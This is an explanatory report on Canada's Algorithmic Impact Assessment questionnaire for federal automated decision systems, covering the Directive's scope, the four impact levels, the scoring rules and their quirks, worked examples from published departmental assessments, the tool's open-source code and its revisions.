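# Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool: questions, scoring, code and reuse

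## What the assessment is for and what its result decides

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) is a scored questionnaire that Canadian federal departments must complete before they launch an automated decision system. A department answers questions about the risks of its project and the safeguards it has planned. The score from its answers places the system at one of four impact levels, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). The higher the level, the more the department must do before and after launch. Officials also call a completed questionnaire an AIA, so a department "publishes its AIA".

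The obligation comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a set of binding rules for federal departments issued by the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees federal spending and administration. The board's civil service arm, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (the Secretariat), maintains the questionnaire and oversees departments' compliance. According to the Secretariat's background page for public servants, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Directive came into effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or procured after April 2020.

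The assessment covers automated decision systems, meaning any technology that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official make one. An administrative decision is one that an authorized official makes under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative, and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. For example, an official grants or refuses a laid-off worker's claim for unemployment benefits under a statute, and the decision affects the worker's income. Clients can be people or businesses, inside Canada or abroad, including federal employees.

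### Which systems and institutions the Directive covers

The definition covers much more than artificial intelligence. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, last updated in June 2025, lists techniques ranging from simple rules and regression to neural networks and generative AI. A system remains in scope even if an officer makes the final decision. If software gives the officer a score, a recommendation or even a summary of the applicant's file, it has contributed to the decision and the department must assess it. The same applies to tools that filter résumés before interviews or estimate the probability that a transaction is fraudulent.

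The Directive does not cover systems that involve no judgment. Software that rejects applicants under 18 is exempt where a regulation clearly sets that age, because it only applies the law. Spam filters, cost calculations from published prices and checks for empty form fields are also exempt. Sorting applications by age and province under a statutory rule is exempt too, but sorting them by "complexity" using criteria defined by a machine is not. Even simple rules can be covered if officials wrote them from their own experience and discretion. A chatbot that directs the public to government websites needs no AIA, but one that officers use to recommend a course of action does.

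An assessment is required only for systems in production, meaning systems whose outputs affect real clients. This includes a small pilot once its results feed into decisions about actual people, but not an experiment in a sandbox. Older systems, such as one from 2015, are exempt until a department modifies them significantly, for instance by upgrading their analytical functions, applying them to a new population or using them for a different service. Security patches, routine maintenance and a like-for-like move to cloud hosting do not trigger the requirement.

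According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's scope guide, the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers about 97 institutions. The best-known exception is the Canada Revenue Agency, the federal tax authority, which is excluded by its own statute. This is a large gap because the Directive governs administrative decisions, and a tax agency makes so many of them. The Canadian Armed Forces are also excluded, although the Department of National Defence is covered. The April 2023 text of the Directive also exempts Agents of Parliament, a group of independent watchdogs that includes the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner.

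A separate policy takes national security systems out of scope, but the Secretariat asks departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow every requirement they can without harming national security. The Secretariat believes departments can publish an AIA in some of these cases, because the questionnaire is designed to avoid releasing sensitive information. A department that is in scope but cannot meet a requirement may ask the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board for an exception. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the project and the department's chief information officer must approve the request first.

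### The procedure, from concept to review

Responsibility rests with the assistant deputy minister who runs the program, or with another person named by the deputy head, the department's top civil servant. The work starts before the questionnaire, because departments must consult their legal services unit at the concept stage, before they develop or buy anything. The lawyers confirm that the program has the authority to automate the decision, and they look for threats to procedural fairness, such as outputs that nobody can explain. They also read licence terms, because a vendor's trade secrets can limit how far a department can test a product it has bought.

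A team completes its first AIA at the beginning of the design phase, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, dated 28 May 2026. A team that learns early that its system is Level III can include a human decision maker in the design, rather than having to rebuild the system a week before launch. The Secretariat recommends that people with different expertise complete the form together, since the questions cover the clients, the business process, the data and the design of the system.

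Besides lawyers, the assessment involves privacy and diversity specialists. The department's access to information and privacy office determines whether the system uses personal information and whether existing privacy assessments cover that use. It also advises on notifying the Privacy Commissioner, and privacy officials review the AIA before it goes online. Diversity and inclusion specialists help with the questions on bias and with Gender-based Analysis Plus (GBA Plus), the federal method for examining how a measure affects people who differ in sex, gender, age, disability, ethnicity and other factors.

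Before production, the department completes the AIA a second time to check that the answers describe the system it built. It publishes the revised version on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for such disclosures, in an accessible format and in English and French. The Secretariat asks departments to publish only the final results, so readers of the portal may never learn whether a project scored higher at the design stage, or what the team changed to lower the score.

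After launch, the department must review, approve and update the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat sets no fixed interval, but it suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle high volumes, affect many clients, operate in a quickly changing environment, or are rated Level III or IV. Only a new AIA with updated project information can lower a system's level; putting the required safeguards in place does not.

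The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance and helps departments interpret the questions. From Level II upwards, outside experts also examine the AIA. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* instructs them to begin by validating the answers and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for an updated AIA, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. But the department's own answers determine whether a peer review happens at all, so a system wrongly scored at Level I never reaches the reviewers who could catch the mistake.

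The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended tightening the Secretariat's supervision by having the responsible assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming compliance and send it to the Secretariat before the system goes into production. Under the Directive's 2023 text, the Treasury Board can respond to a department that breaks the rules with any measure it thinks appropriate and the Financial Administration Act allows.

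### What Appendix C requires at each level

Appendix C of the Directive sets out the duties that apply at each impact level. The table lists the main duties from the April 2023 version, which the Secretariat has since revised.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
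| GBA Plus | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | As Level II, plus published documentation about the system | As Level III |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | Human intervention points during the process; a human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results, published | Individual explanation with each refusal or regulatory action, plus a published general one | As Level II | As Level II |
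| Staff training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

Unlike level I, level II requires the department to have an outside expert review the file, tell clients in advance that an automated system is involved, and give anyone it refuses an explanation specific to their case. Peer review takes the longest of these, and the Secretariat suggests that departments allow one to three months for it. Reviewers need at least five years of relevant work experience, or a mix of education and experience that the department accepts, and they must declare conflicts of interest. The department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live.

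The main change from Level II to Level III is that a person must make the final decision. At Level II, a department may let a hypothetical benefits system sort applications and approve the clear cases with no officer involved. At Level III, an officer must make the final decision on every application, because the rule covers approvals as well as refusals. The department may then lose much of the time it hoped to save. A department whose tool only advises officers loses far less at Level III, since a person already decides. It still has to define the intervention points, put staff through courses, publish more about the system, prepare for outages and get the deputy head's approval. The number of peer reviewers and the duty to explain refusals are the same at both levels.

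*Law at the Speed of AI*, a legal study from November 2026, gives the same account of the human decision rule at the top two levels. It also suggests that the Directive may extend to AI agents that delegate tasks or carry out transactions, since the Directive covers any system that assists or replaces human judgment.

It is less clear how much protection the rule offers, because the 2023 text requires a human to make the final decision but does not specify how closely that person must review the system's output. A hurried officer could approve one recommendation after another without examining them closely. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat addressed this in a consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Under the draft, humans at Levels III and IV would review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness and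 could override them. At Levels I and II, the system could still decide alone, but humans would take part in quality assurance and could override it.

Level IV adds a second expert, and the request for approval goes to the Treasury Board. The experts must produce at least two independent reports, whereas reviewers at Level II or III may combine their findings in one. Government reviewers at the lower levels can be qualified experts from any federal, provincial, territorial or municipal institution, but for Level IV the 2023 text lists only three federal bodies: the National Research Council, Statistics Canada and the Communications Security Establishment, the agency for signals intelligence and cybersecurity.

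The November 2024 draft would also have raised the minimum requirements. Clients would receive notice even at Level I, staff would receive training at every level, and the assistant deputy minister would approve systems at Levels I and II, where the 2023 text requires no approval. Refused clients would learn the principal factors behind the system's output and how officers had used that output. These were proposals, and the adopted text does not follow the draft exactly. The Secretariat's tool page of May 2026 cites different subsection numbers for GBA Plus and legal consultation than the draft does. The Secretariat's peer review guide, which fits the newer numbering, keeps the reviewer counts in the table and still refers to continuity plans at Levels III and IV.

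### What a department owes at every level

A department with a low-scoring system still has more obligations than the Level I column suggests. Under section 6 of the 2023 text, it must publish an AIA for every system in scope. Before launch, it must have processes for testing its data and model for unintended bias, and afterwards it must monitor the outcomes on a schedule. It must validate that the data are relevant, accurate and up to date, keep them traceable and secure, and document the system's decisions. It must tell clients how they can challenge a decision and publish information on how well the system meets the program's objectives. If the software is proprietary, the government must retain the right to access and test it for an audit, an investigation or a court case. The 2024 draft would have added a duty to record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to act on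 the findings.

A Level I system must still meet the duties to test, monitor and offer recourse, but the results page that a department receives does not make this obvious. On one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* forms, which a department completed with an older version of the tool for a system that handles benefit claims, the requirements specific to Level I begin with "None" for peer review, GBA Plus and notice. A hurried manager could conclude that the system has no requirements, but these entries cover only the duties that vary with the score. Any legal requirements to give reasons also still apply, because Appendix C's rules on explanation add to existing law.

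## The questions and how answers become an impact level

The current questionnaire has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, which concern safeguards. A department's answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score, and those to the mitigation questions to a separate mitigation score. The table gives the maximum score that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets for each area. The sample questions, some shortened, come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a revision whose 13 sections match those of the current form.

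| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Does the line of business serve equity denied groups? |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed the system? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Will the algorithm continue to learn and evolve as it is used? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does the decision pertain to any of these categories? |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Are the impacts resulting from the decision reversible? |
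| Data | 16 | 55 | Will the system use personal information as input data? |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Did you consult the clients most affected? |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | Is there a recourse process for clients to challenge the decision? |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | |

### What each area covers

The questions in the project area are more about the system's setting than its software. A team states whether the program attracts public scrutiny or frequent litigation, and whether fraudsters might target the system for money. It also answers open questions, for example about trade-offs between clients' interests and the program's objectives. In published results from version 0.10.0 of the tool, only multiple-choice answers carry points, so written explanations don't affect the score.

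Under "system", the team reports who built and configured the software and whether staff could do the work without it during a long outage. The algorithm questions cover trade secrets, processes that are hard to explain, and variables that could act as proxies for protected characteristics, as a postal code might act as a proxy for ethnicity.

The only question about the decision is a checklist of seven named categories, including social assistance, employment, and access and mobility (which covers immigration), plus "other". There are eight boxes and a maximum of eight points, so each box is probably worth one point. If so, a decision about immigration scores the same here as one about a commercial fishing licence, and any difference between their scores has to come from the impact area.

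In the impact area, the team rates the possible effects on rights, equality and privacy, on health, on economic interests and on the environment, each on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". It also reports how long the effects could last, what proportion of clients the system will cover, and how serious it would be to wrongly include or overlook someone. The data area carries slightly more points than the impact area. Its questions concern personal information, security classification, the number of sources, connections to other IT systems, and bias in the training data.

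The mitigation questions about consultation cover colleagues, outside groups and the clients the system will affect most. The much longer list of de-risking measures covers data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A team might report that it tests its datasets for bias, records every recommendation in an audit trail, or removes identifying details from personal information.

Many of these questions have two wordings. Teams at the design stage state what they will do, while teams at the implementation stage state what they have done. In version 0.10.0, a "yes" on documented bias testing earned two points under either wording, so a planned safeguard scored the same as a working one until the department completed its second assessment before launch.

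### From points to a level

Let R be the raw impact score and M the mitigation score. The Secretariat's rules for the current score, S, come to this:

- If M is less than 80% of 77, which is 61.6, then S = R.
- If M is 61.6 or more, then S = 0.85 × R.
- The percentage is 100 × S ÷ 169.

Points are whole numbers, so a department needs 62 mitigation points to get the deduction. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%. In raw points, the bands are as follows.

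| Level | R without the deduction | R with the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–42 | 0–49 |
| II | 44–84 | 52–99 |
| III | 87–126 | 102–149 |
| IV | 129–169 | 152–169 |

A few scores are missing from the table because the published bands have gaps. For example, a raw score of 43 comes to 25.4%, which falls between the top of Level I and the bottom of Level II, and the Secretariat does not assign it to either on its page.

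Published results answer only part of this question. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an AI assistant that advises staff on a backlog of federal employees' pay cases. Under version 0.10.0 of the tool, the assistant scored 54 out of 126 for raw impact and 38 out of 46 (82.6%) for mitigation, so it qualified for the deduction. The deductionLowers the raw score to exactly 45.9, which the form shows as a current score of 46. The tool therefore rounds the score to a whole number, at least for display, but 46 out of 126 is 36.5%, too far from any boundary to show how the tool handles the gaps.

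Users of that version have read Level I as 0 to 31 points and Level II as 32 to 63. On that reading, a score of 25.4% is already Level II, and the true boundary is 25%. If the current tool works the same way, Level II starts at 43 points, Level III at 85 and Level IV at 127. Rounding could then change the level. A raw score of 149 becomes 126.65 after the deduction, which is just under 75%, but rounding it to 127 puts it just over.

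In the pay assessment, the department described the decision but recorded no category for it. The points for its other answers add up to exactly 54, so the missing answer added nothing. It is harder to tell whether the tool also reduced the maximum score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gave the decision area seven points in May 2024, so leaving them out would reduce the maximum from 126 to 119, but a score of 46 is Level II either way. The Secretariat publishes one fixed maximum for each version, which suggests that a skipped question lowers the percentage. The blank online form for version 0.10.0, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, starts with a score of 0 and Impact Level 1.

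### A worked example: recalculating unemployment benefits

Employment and Social Development Canada, the department responsible for unemployment benefits, published a complete set of answers and points for one of its models. Officers must recalculate a claim when new information arrives, such as a corrected employment record. These recalculations have produced about 300,000 work items a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The program could then close the "no change" cases and send the rest to officers.

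In the Government of Canada results form for this project, also version 0.10.0, the raw score is 30:

- **Project, 2 points:** without the system, the department could not deliver the service in a timely or efficient way.
- **Decision, 1 point:** the decision concerns social assistance.
- **Impact, 9 points:** partial automation earns two points, and the lowest option on each of seven scales earns one.
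- **Data, 18 points:** personal information, multiple data sources and a link to other IT systems earn four points each. Using people's information in decisions about those same people earns two, and four smaller items earn one each.

The algorithm area adds no points. The mitigation score is 29 out of 46, or 63%, eight points short of the 37 needed for a deduction. The current score therefore stays at 30 out of 126, or 23.8%, which is Level I. An earlier Government of Canada assessment of benefit recalculations was Level II with only 27 points, which implies that it used a version of the tool with a lower maximum score.

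The result is close to the Level II boundary. Three more points would have brought the score to 33, or 26.2%, which is clearly Level II, and a single different answer could have added them. The benefits team answered "no" when asked whether clients were particularly vulnerable, although its clients were people claiming unemployment benefits. The pay team answered "yes" for federal employees and received three points. The benefits team also answered that its system required no judgment or discretion. A "yes" to that question was worth four points in the pay assessment and would have brought the benefits model to 27%. With either change, the benefits model would have needed a peer review and the other Level II safeguards.

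Several of the department's other answers are open to question. It rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", but acknowledged that in the worst case the model would mark a claim as unchanged when the person was owed more. The department says the model identifies unchanged claims correctly 90% of the time. Staff randomly check those claims and recalculate if a client inquires, but someone who does not know about an underpayment has little reason to inquire. The department also answered that the process was not difficult to interpret or explain, but later answered that the system could not produce reasons for its recommendations.

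The team's clearest inconsistency was in its answers about connections to other systems. It told the tool that the system would interface with other IT systems, which added four points to the raw score, but later answered that the information stayed within a closed system with no connections to any other system, which added one point to the mitigation score. Correcting either answer would leave the project at Level I, with a raw score of 26 or a mitigation score of 28. Public Services and Procurement Canada gave the same two answers, and the tool produced a result both times despite the contradiction.

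### How the design can misplace a project

A department with a raw score of 99 on the current version gets no deduction if it has 61 mitigation points, so its score is 99 ÷ 169, or 58.6%, which is Level III. With 62 points, a 15% deduction lowers its score to 84.15, or 49.8%. That is Level II, where the Directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision. In version 0.10.0, a department could earn one point by promising to publish its process for testing data for bias. Neither the first 61 points nor the last 15 would change the level in this example. If the deduction grew in proportion to the mitigation score, one extra point would change the deduction by only about 0.2 percentage points.

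The deduction often makes no difference to the level. Based on the two columns of the band table, it lowers a project's level for 40 of the 170 possible raw scores, leaving aside those in the gaps. It did not change the pay assistant's level on the older version, because the score before the deduction, 54 (42.9%), was already Level II. A second Government of Canada copy of that assessment, which describes the assistant as running on synthetic data, has a mitigation score of 37, the lowest that qualified for the deduction.

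A high mitigation score does not guarantee any particular safeguard. In the copy with 38 mitigation points, the pay team answered "no" when asked whether it would have a recourse process for clients who wanted to challenge a decision. The Directive requires recourse at every level, but the team lost two points for this answer and still qualified for the deduction.

Adding up the areas causes a different problem, because the calculation has no override for a single extreme answer. A project with full marks in the impact area and no points elsewhere would have 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II. It would need another 35 points from areas such as data and project to be clearly in Level III. A project with full marks everywhere except impact would reach 69% and be Level III. Neither project is realistic, because a decision that can ruin someone's life usually also involves personal information,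 legal risk and vulnerable clients, which all add points. But in its May 2024 guidance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described very high impact decisions as irreversible and perpetual, and a department could select both of those answers and still score well below Level IV.

Uncertainty can also lower the result. If a team does not know the answer to a question, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs it to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the team gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it can understate the risk on risk questions. A team that does not know whether a decision can be reversed would select "reversible", and its project would appear less risky than that of a team that had studied the question and found lasting harm.

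The 2025 wording eases this in places by letting teams answer "unsure" about whether their data are representative or biased. They must explain why, but the text does not include the points for that answer. The Secretariat gives no reason for its rule on unknown answers. One possible defence is that a team knows little at the design stage and must complete the form again before launch, but this works only if the team has found the answers by then.

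### The case for weighted points

The Secretariat justifies the scoring by saying that it weights each question by the risk the answer introduces or mitigates, and that it intends the requirements to be proportionate to the resulting level. For *AI Governance on the Ground*, a World Privacy Forum article, Kaye (2024) interviewed two of the officials responsible. Dawn Hall, an adviser at the Secretariat, described the scoring as a way to match the strictness of the requirements to the risk of the system. According to Kaye, the officials set each question's points by judging its significance relative to the others, and the use of personal data is one of the factors that raise the total.

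This is a reasonable case for having a score. Without one, each department would have to argue for its own level, and a minor sorting tool might face the same requirements as a system that refuses benefits. Points also let a department see which answers contributed most. The case is weaker for the details of the scoring, because relative weights don't require a sudden 15% deduction at 80%, or the lowest score for an unknown risk. Kaye also warns that errors in such scores and misinterpretation of them can create risks, especially where documentation and guidance are lacking. A manager would be wrong to read "23.8%" as a measurement of harm, since more than half of the points came from facts about data.

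### Why safeguards can lower the score but not the level

The Secretariat's rule that the required safeguards cannot lower a project's level is compatible with the deduction because the two apply at different times. The deduction is part of calculating the level and is based on the safeguards the department reports when it completes the form. The level then determines which Appendix C measures the department must take. A department that scores Level III and then arranges its peer review and staff training cannot subtract anything from that score.

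The mitigation questions also cover bias testing, recourse and GBA Plus, which the Directive requires for a Level III system. Suppose the project with a raw score of 99 has 55 mitigation points at the design stage and is Level III. Over the following months, the team adds a GBA Plus of its data, a log of human overrides and several other measures it had not planned, which raise its mitigation score to 62. When the team completes the mandatory second assessment, the project is Level II. The Secretariat's rule still holds formally, because only the new assessment changed the level, but the added safeguards changed the answers in that assessment.

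Safeguards may also affect the raw score directly. The impact area covers whether a team has tested how well the system performs for clients of different ages, genders, ethnicities and abilities, and the data area covers measures to ensure personal information is accurate. Where a "no" to such a question adds risk points, a department that adopts the safeguard lowers its raw score in the next assessment, even if it never reaches 62 mitigation points.

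## The public code and how the versions changed the scoring

An early draft of the AIA from 2018, still online as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had about 57 questions. An answer could earn separate points on five criteria: impact on individuals and entities, impact on government institutions, data management, procedural fairness, and complexity. The results page showed a separate total and percentage for each criterion instead of a single score. Some point values were fractions, such as 1.1 or 1.5 under procedural fairness, whereas published assessments from later versions use whole points.

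The designers were unsure about this scheme. Noel Corriveau described scoring as the team's greatest challenge in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 workshop paper for the machine-learning conference NIPS. Corriveau, a government lawyer assigned to the Secretariat as an AI adviser, wrote that the team had developed two scoring systems, neither of them optimal, but did not describe them. Corriveau hoped that researchers at the conference would suggest others and run real cases through the questionnaire to check whether the levels came out as expected.

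Part of the difficulty was probably that the planned Directive needed a single level from 1 to 4, which required a rule for combining the five scores. Corriveau also wrote that answers would "add or remove risk" within each category, so a good safeguard could have offset a risk directly. The later design counts safeguards in a separate mitigation score, which has no effect until it reaches 80% of its maximum.

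### Open development in 2019

The team built the next version in public. According to the Government of Canada's project wiki of 21 March 2019, several teams had offered to help, so the project opened parallel prototypes in Python, C# and JavaScript. The first working version was due on 29 March. The team planned to spend the following six weeks consulting departments about the questions, answers and scoring, and to put a revised form online every week. It also wanted a simple interface through which officials could edit the questions and weights themselves.

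The Directive took effect on 1 April 2019, three days after that deadline, so the scoring it relied on was still open to weekly changes. This did little harm, because the Directive applied only to systems that departments developed or procured from April 2020.

The JavaScript prototype became the official tool. The Government of Canada's entry in an OECD catalogue of public-sector tools describes the 2019 release as a form of around 60 questions that other organizations could adapt.

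### How the code stores questions and points

The questions, possible answers and points are in one text file, survey-enfr.json, according to the Government of Canada's README for the project. The file uses JSON, a common format for structured data that people can read in any text editor. Each question and answer appears in both languages, so the English and French forms share the same points.

The developers wrote each answer's points into its value. In the README's example, "Yes" has the value item1-3, meaning answer 1, three points, and "No" has the value item2-0, meaning answer 2, no points. SurveyJS, a library for building online forms, turns the file into a questionnaire. It was designed for ordinary surveys, so the developers had to adapt it to handle weighted answers. The pages around the questionnaire use Vue.js, a framework for web applications. The application combines the risk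 and mitigation points into a result.

Because an answer's name includes its points, the name changes from item1-3 to item1-4 if the Secretariat raises the answer from three points to four. A file of answers saved under one version may therefore not load properly in another.

Answers stay in the user's browser. The Government of Canada says on the tool's page that it has no access to them, and users who want to keep their work must save it as a JSON file and upload it again later. The government also invites teams to use the tool as often as they need. Keeping answers in the browser protects unfinished plans and personal details, but it also leaves the Secretariat with no record of earlier attempts. A team could try several sets of answers, watch the level change and publish only the last set.

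Open code also lets outsiders, such as journalists or immigration lawyers, look up how many points an answer earns, recalculate a published score, or enter a hypothetical system and see which level it reaches. They can report bugs and propose changes on the project's GitHub page, although only the government can change the official version. The weights file doesn't include the Secretariat's reasons for making one answer worth three points and another worth one.

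The MIT licence lets anyone copy, modify and reuse the code as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. It does not cover the Canada wordmark and related graphics, which remain protected. Deleting a single line removes the federal template, and governments abroad have adapted the tool for their own use.

The systems that departments assess may be less open than the tool. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed dropping the Directive's requirement to release source code, on the grounds that the government no longer had to release any of its other code.

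### What the third and fourth reviews added

The Secretariat reviewed the Directive every six months at first and now reviews it every two years. The first review mainly clarified and strengthened the Directive's requirements, and the second produced guidelines for interpreting them. The third and fourth changed the questionnaire substantially.

| Version | Risk questions | Mitigation questions | Maximum raw impact score | Maximum mitigation score |
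|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft | About 57 in total | | Five separate scores | |
| 2019 release | About 60 in total | | – | – |
| Before the third review | 48 | 33 | – | – |
| 0.10.0, after the third review (2023) | 51 | 34 | 126 | 46 |
| After the fourth review (2025) | 65 | 41 | 169 | 75 in October 2025, 77 in May 2026 |

*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a consultation report by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies of the Secretariat's AI policy team, found that the Directive did not properly consider a department's justification for automating and did not check whether a system would stay within limits based on users' needs and the program's objectives. The report recommended adding questions about the reasons for automation. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), in effect from 25 April 2023, introduced those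 questions and others about potential impacts on persons with disabilities.

Version 0.10.0 therefore includes questions on what clients need, whether the department considered alternatives and what would happen without the system. Most of the new questions about reasons call for written answers, which earn no points, and a team can treat them as a formality. In its 2024 assessment of the benefit recalculation model, Employment and Social Development Canada answered six questions with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog, including why it preferred automation, what the public would gain and why the effect on people's rights would be small.

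*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the Secretariat's team adjusted the scoring as it added questions. Over the years, the team also added questions on personal information and on data from which a department has removed identifying details.

The fourth review went further. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted on it from 19 November 2024 to 8 January 2025 (*Consultations on the 4th Review*, 2024). Officials wanted a clearer and more thorough questionnaire, a better assessment of human rights and stronger protection for persons with disabilities. They proposed asking whether teams had tested the system for clients of different ages, genders and races, whether it met a national accessibility standard, and how badly it could affect someone it wrongly included or overlooked.

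The 2024 consultation document included a proposed checklist of groups the system might affect, such as Indigenous Peoples, women, youth and seniors. In the Government of Canada's text from spring 2025, a team instead states whether its program serves "equity denied groups" and names them in its own words. The Secretariat also dropped a proposed question on whether the system's effectiveness outweighed its potential impacts, which would have required teams to make an overall judgment.

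The fourth review also changed how much each area can contribute to the raw score.

| Area | Maximum in 0.10.0 | Share | Maximum after the fourth review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 21% | 22 | 13% |
| System | 0 | 0% | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 6 | 5% | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 7 | 6% | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 42 | 33% | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 44 | 35% | 55 | 33% |
| **Total** | **126** | | **169** | |

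Questions about the system and the algorithm now hold 19% of the points, up from 5%. In version 0.10.0, the algorithm area had only two questions, on trade secrets and on processes that are hard to explain, and the system area had a single checklist worth no points. Buying a model that kept learning after launch therefore added nothing to a project's score. The new questions also lower the percentage score of simple software built in-house if it earns few of the 32 points available in these two areas, because the unused points still count toward the maximum.

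Some of the new system questions used to be mitigation questions. In the 0.10.0 form, a team earned two mitigation points for assigning accountability for the system, and the form also listed control over access to the system as a safeguard. In the 2025 text, both questions are in the system section, where points count as risk. A department that has these arrangements no longer gets credit towards the 15% deduction, and one that lacks them presumably adds to its raw score. This is stricter on departments that would never have reached the 80% threshold, because lacking these safeguards previously did not affect their scores.

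The official question counts understate how much the form grew. The decision area has the same two questions in the 2025 text as in version 0.10.0, a written description and a checklist, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat now counts one, apparently because it leaves out written answers. The earlier increase from 48 to 51 also understates the growth, since the benefits team's risk section went from 35 numbered questions under version 0.9.1 to 52 under 0.10.0.

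The mitigation maximum changed again after the fourth review. It was 75 on the Secretariat's page in October 2025, so a department needed 60 points for the deduction. By May 2026 the maximum was 77, still with 41 questions, and a department needed 62. Either the Secretariat changed the points or it corrected an error on the page. A project with a raw score of 99 and 60 mitigation points would have been Level II under the October figures and Level III under the May figures.

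Departments could use the previous version until 31 December 2025, so an assessment from late that year may be on either scale. Readers need the version number to interpret the score. For example, 42 points is 33% (Level II) in version 0.10.0 but 25% (Level I) on the current scale.

### One project under two versions

Employment and Social Development Canada assessed its benefit recalculation model under two versions of the tool. The model scored 27 points and was rated Level II under version 0.9.1, then scored 30 points but received the lower Level I rating under version 0.10.0.

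The two assessments describe the same project at different stages. In an update to its *Reducing Employment Insurance Backlog* (2023), Employment and Social Development Canada explains that the project continues as "Employment Insurance Machine Learning Workload", the subject of the second assessment. The same official completed both forms, and both models are random forests with the same three outcomes. The Open Government Portal lists the first assessment as released on 28 June 2023 and the second on 16 April 2024, nine days before existing systems had to comply with the amended Directive.

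The published forms make it possible to trace the whole difference of three points.

| Question | Version 0.9.1 | Version 0.10.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation | Yes: 3 | No: 0 |
| Role of the system | Replaces a human decision: 3 | Partial automation: 2 |
| Connection to other IT systems | No: 0 | Yes: 4 |
| Consequence of not deploying the system | Not on the form | Late or inefficient service: 2 |
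| Effect on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy | Not on the form | Little to no impact: 1 |
| All other answers | 21 | 21 |
| **Raw impact score** | **27** | **30** |

The earlier Government of Canada form does not give the maximum score. If Level II began just above 25%, as it appears to in later versions, 27 points could be Level II only if the maximum was below 108. In version 0.10.0 the maximum was 126, so 27 points would have been 21%.

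Swapping the answers between the versions separates the effect of the tool from that of the team's changes. With its earlier answers on scrutiny and IT connections, the team would still have been at Level I under 0.10.0, with 29 points, or 23%. With its later answers to those two questions, it would still have been at Level II under 0.9.1, with 28 points, assuming it again reported that the system replaced a human decision. The new version therefore explains the drop in level. But the result was close. If the team had reported the IT connection and also kept its "yes" on public scrutiny, it would have scored 33 points and stayed at Level II.

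The department first classed the system as replacing a human decision and later as supporting an officer, but its role may not have changed. In both forms, the department wrote that the model would let the program close recalculations that made no difference to the claimant.

At the lower level, the department no longer had to get a peer review or notify clients, even though it was by then using the model more widely. The earlier project had undergone a peer review, according to Employment and Social Development Canada, and covered a single run on claims from before March 2020. By the second assessment, the department planned to keep using and testing the model to reduce its inventories "in the coming years", according to the Government of Canada's record for the project.

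The second assessment also contains less information about possible harm. In the first, the department estimated that about 10% of recalculations would change a benefit, and that a claimant wrongly marked "no change" would lose $300 at the median or $900 on average. The second repeats the model's 90% accuracy for unchanged claims but omits these figures. Without the 10% estimate, readers cannot tell that the accuracy figure may mean little, because a rule that marked every claim "no change" would also be right about 90% of the time.

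## What completed assessments show and who has reused the tool

Departments published few AIAs at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, written in the Directive's early days, repeats a *Globe and Mail* report that only one had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. Researchers in Western News (2024) counted 18 in April 2024, and Kaye counted 22 that August.

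At least four more have followed. The Canada Border Services Agency (2024) released one for its Remote Reporting program in November 2024. A month later, according to the Open Government Portal, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police released one for software that helps transcribe and translate speech. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC, 2025) published one for facial recognition for passports in August 2025 and another for study permit extensions in November. That makes at least 26, provided no department has withdrawn one.

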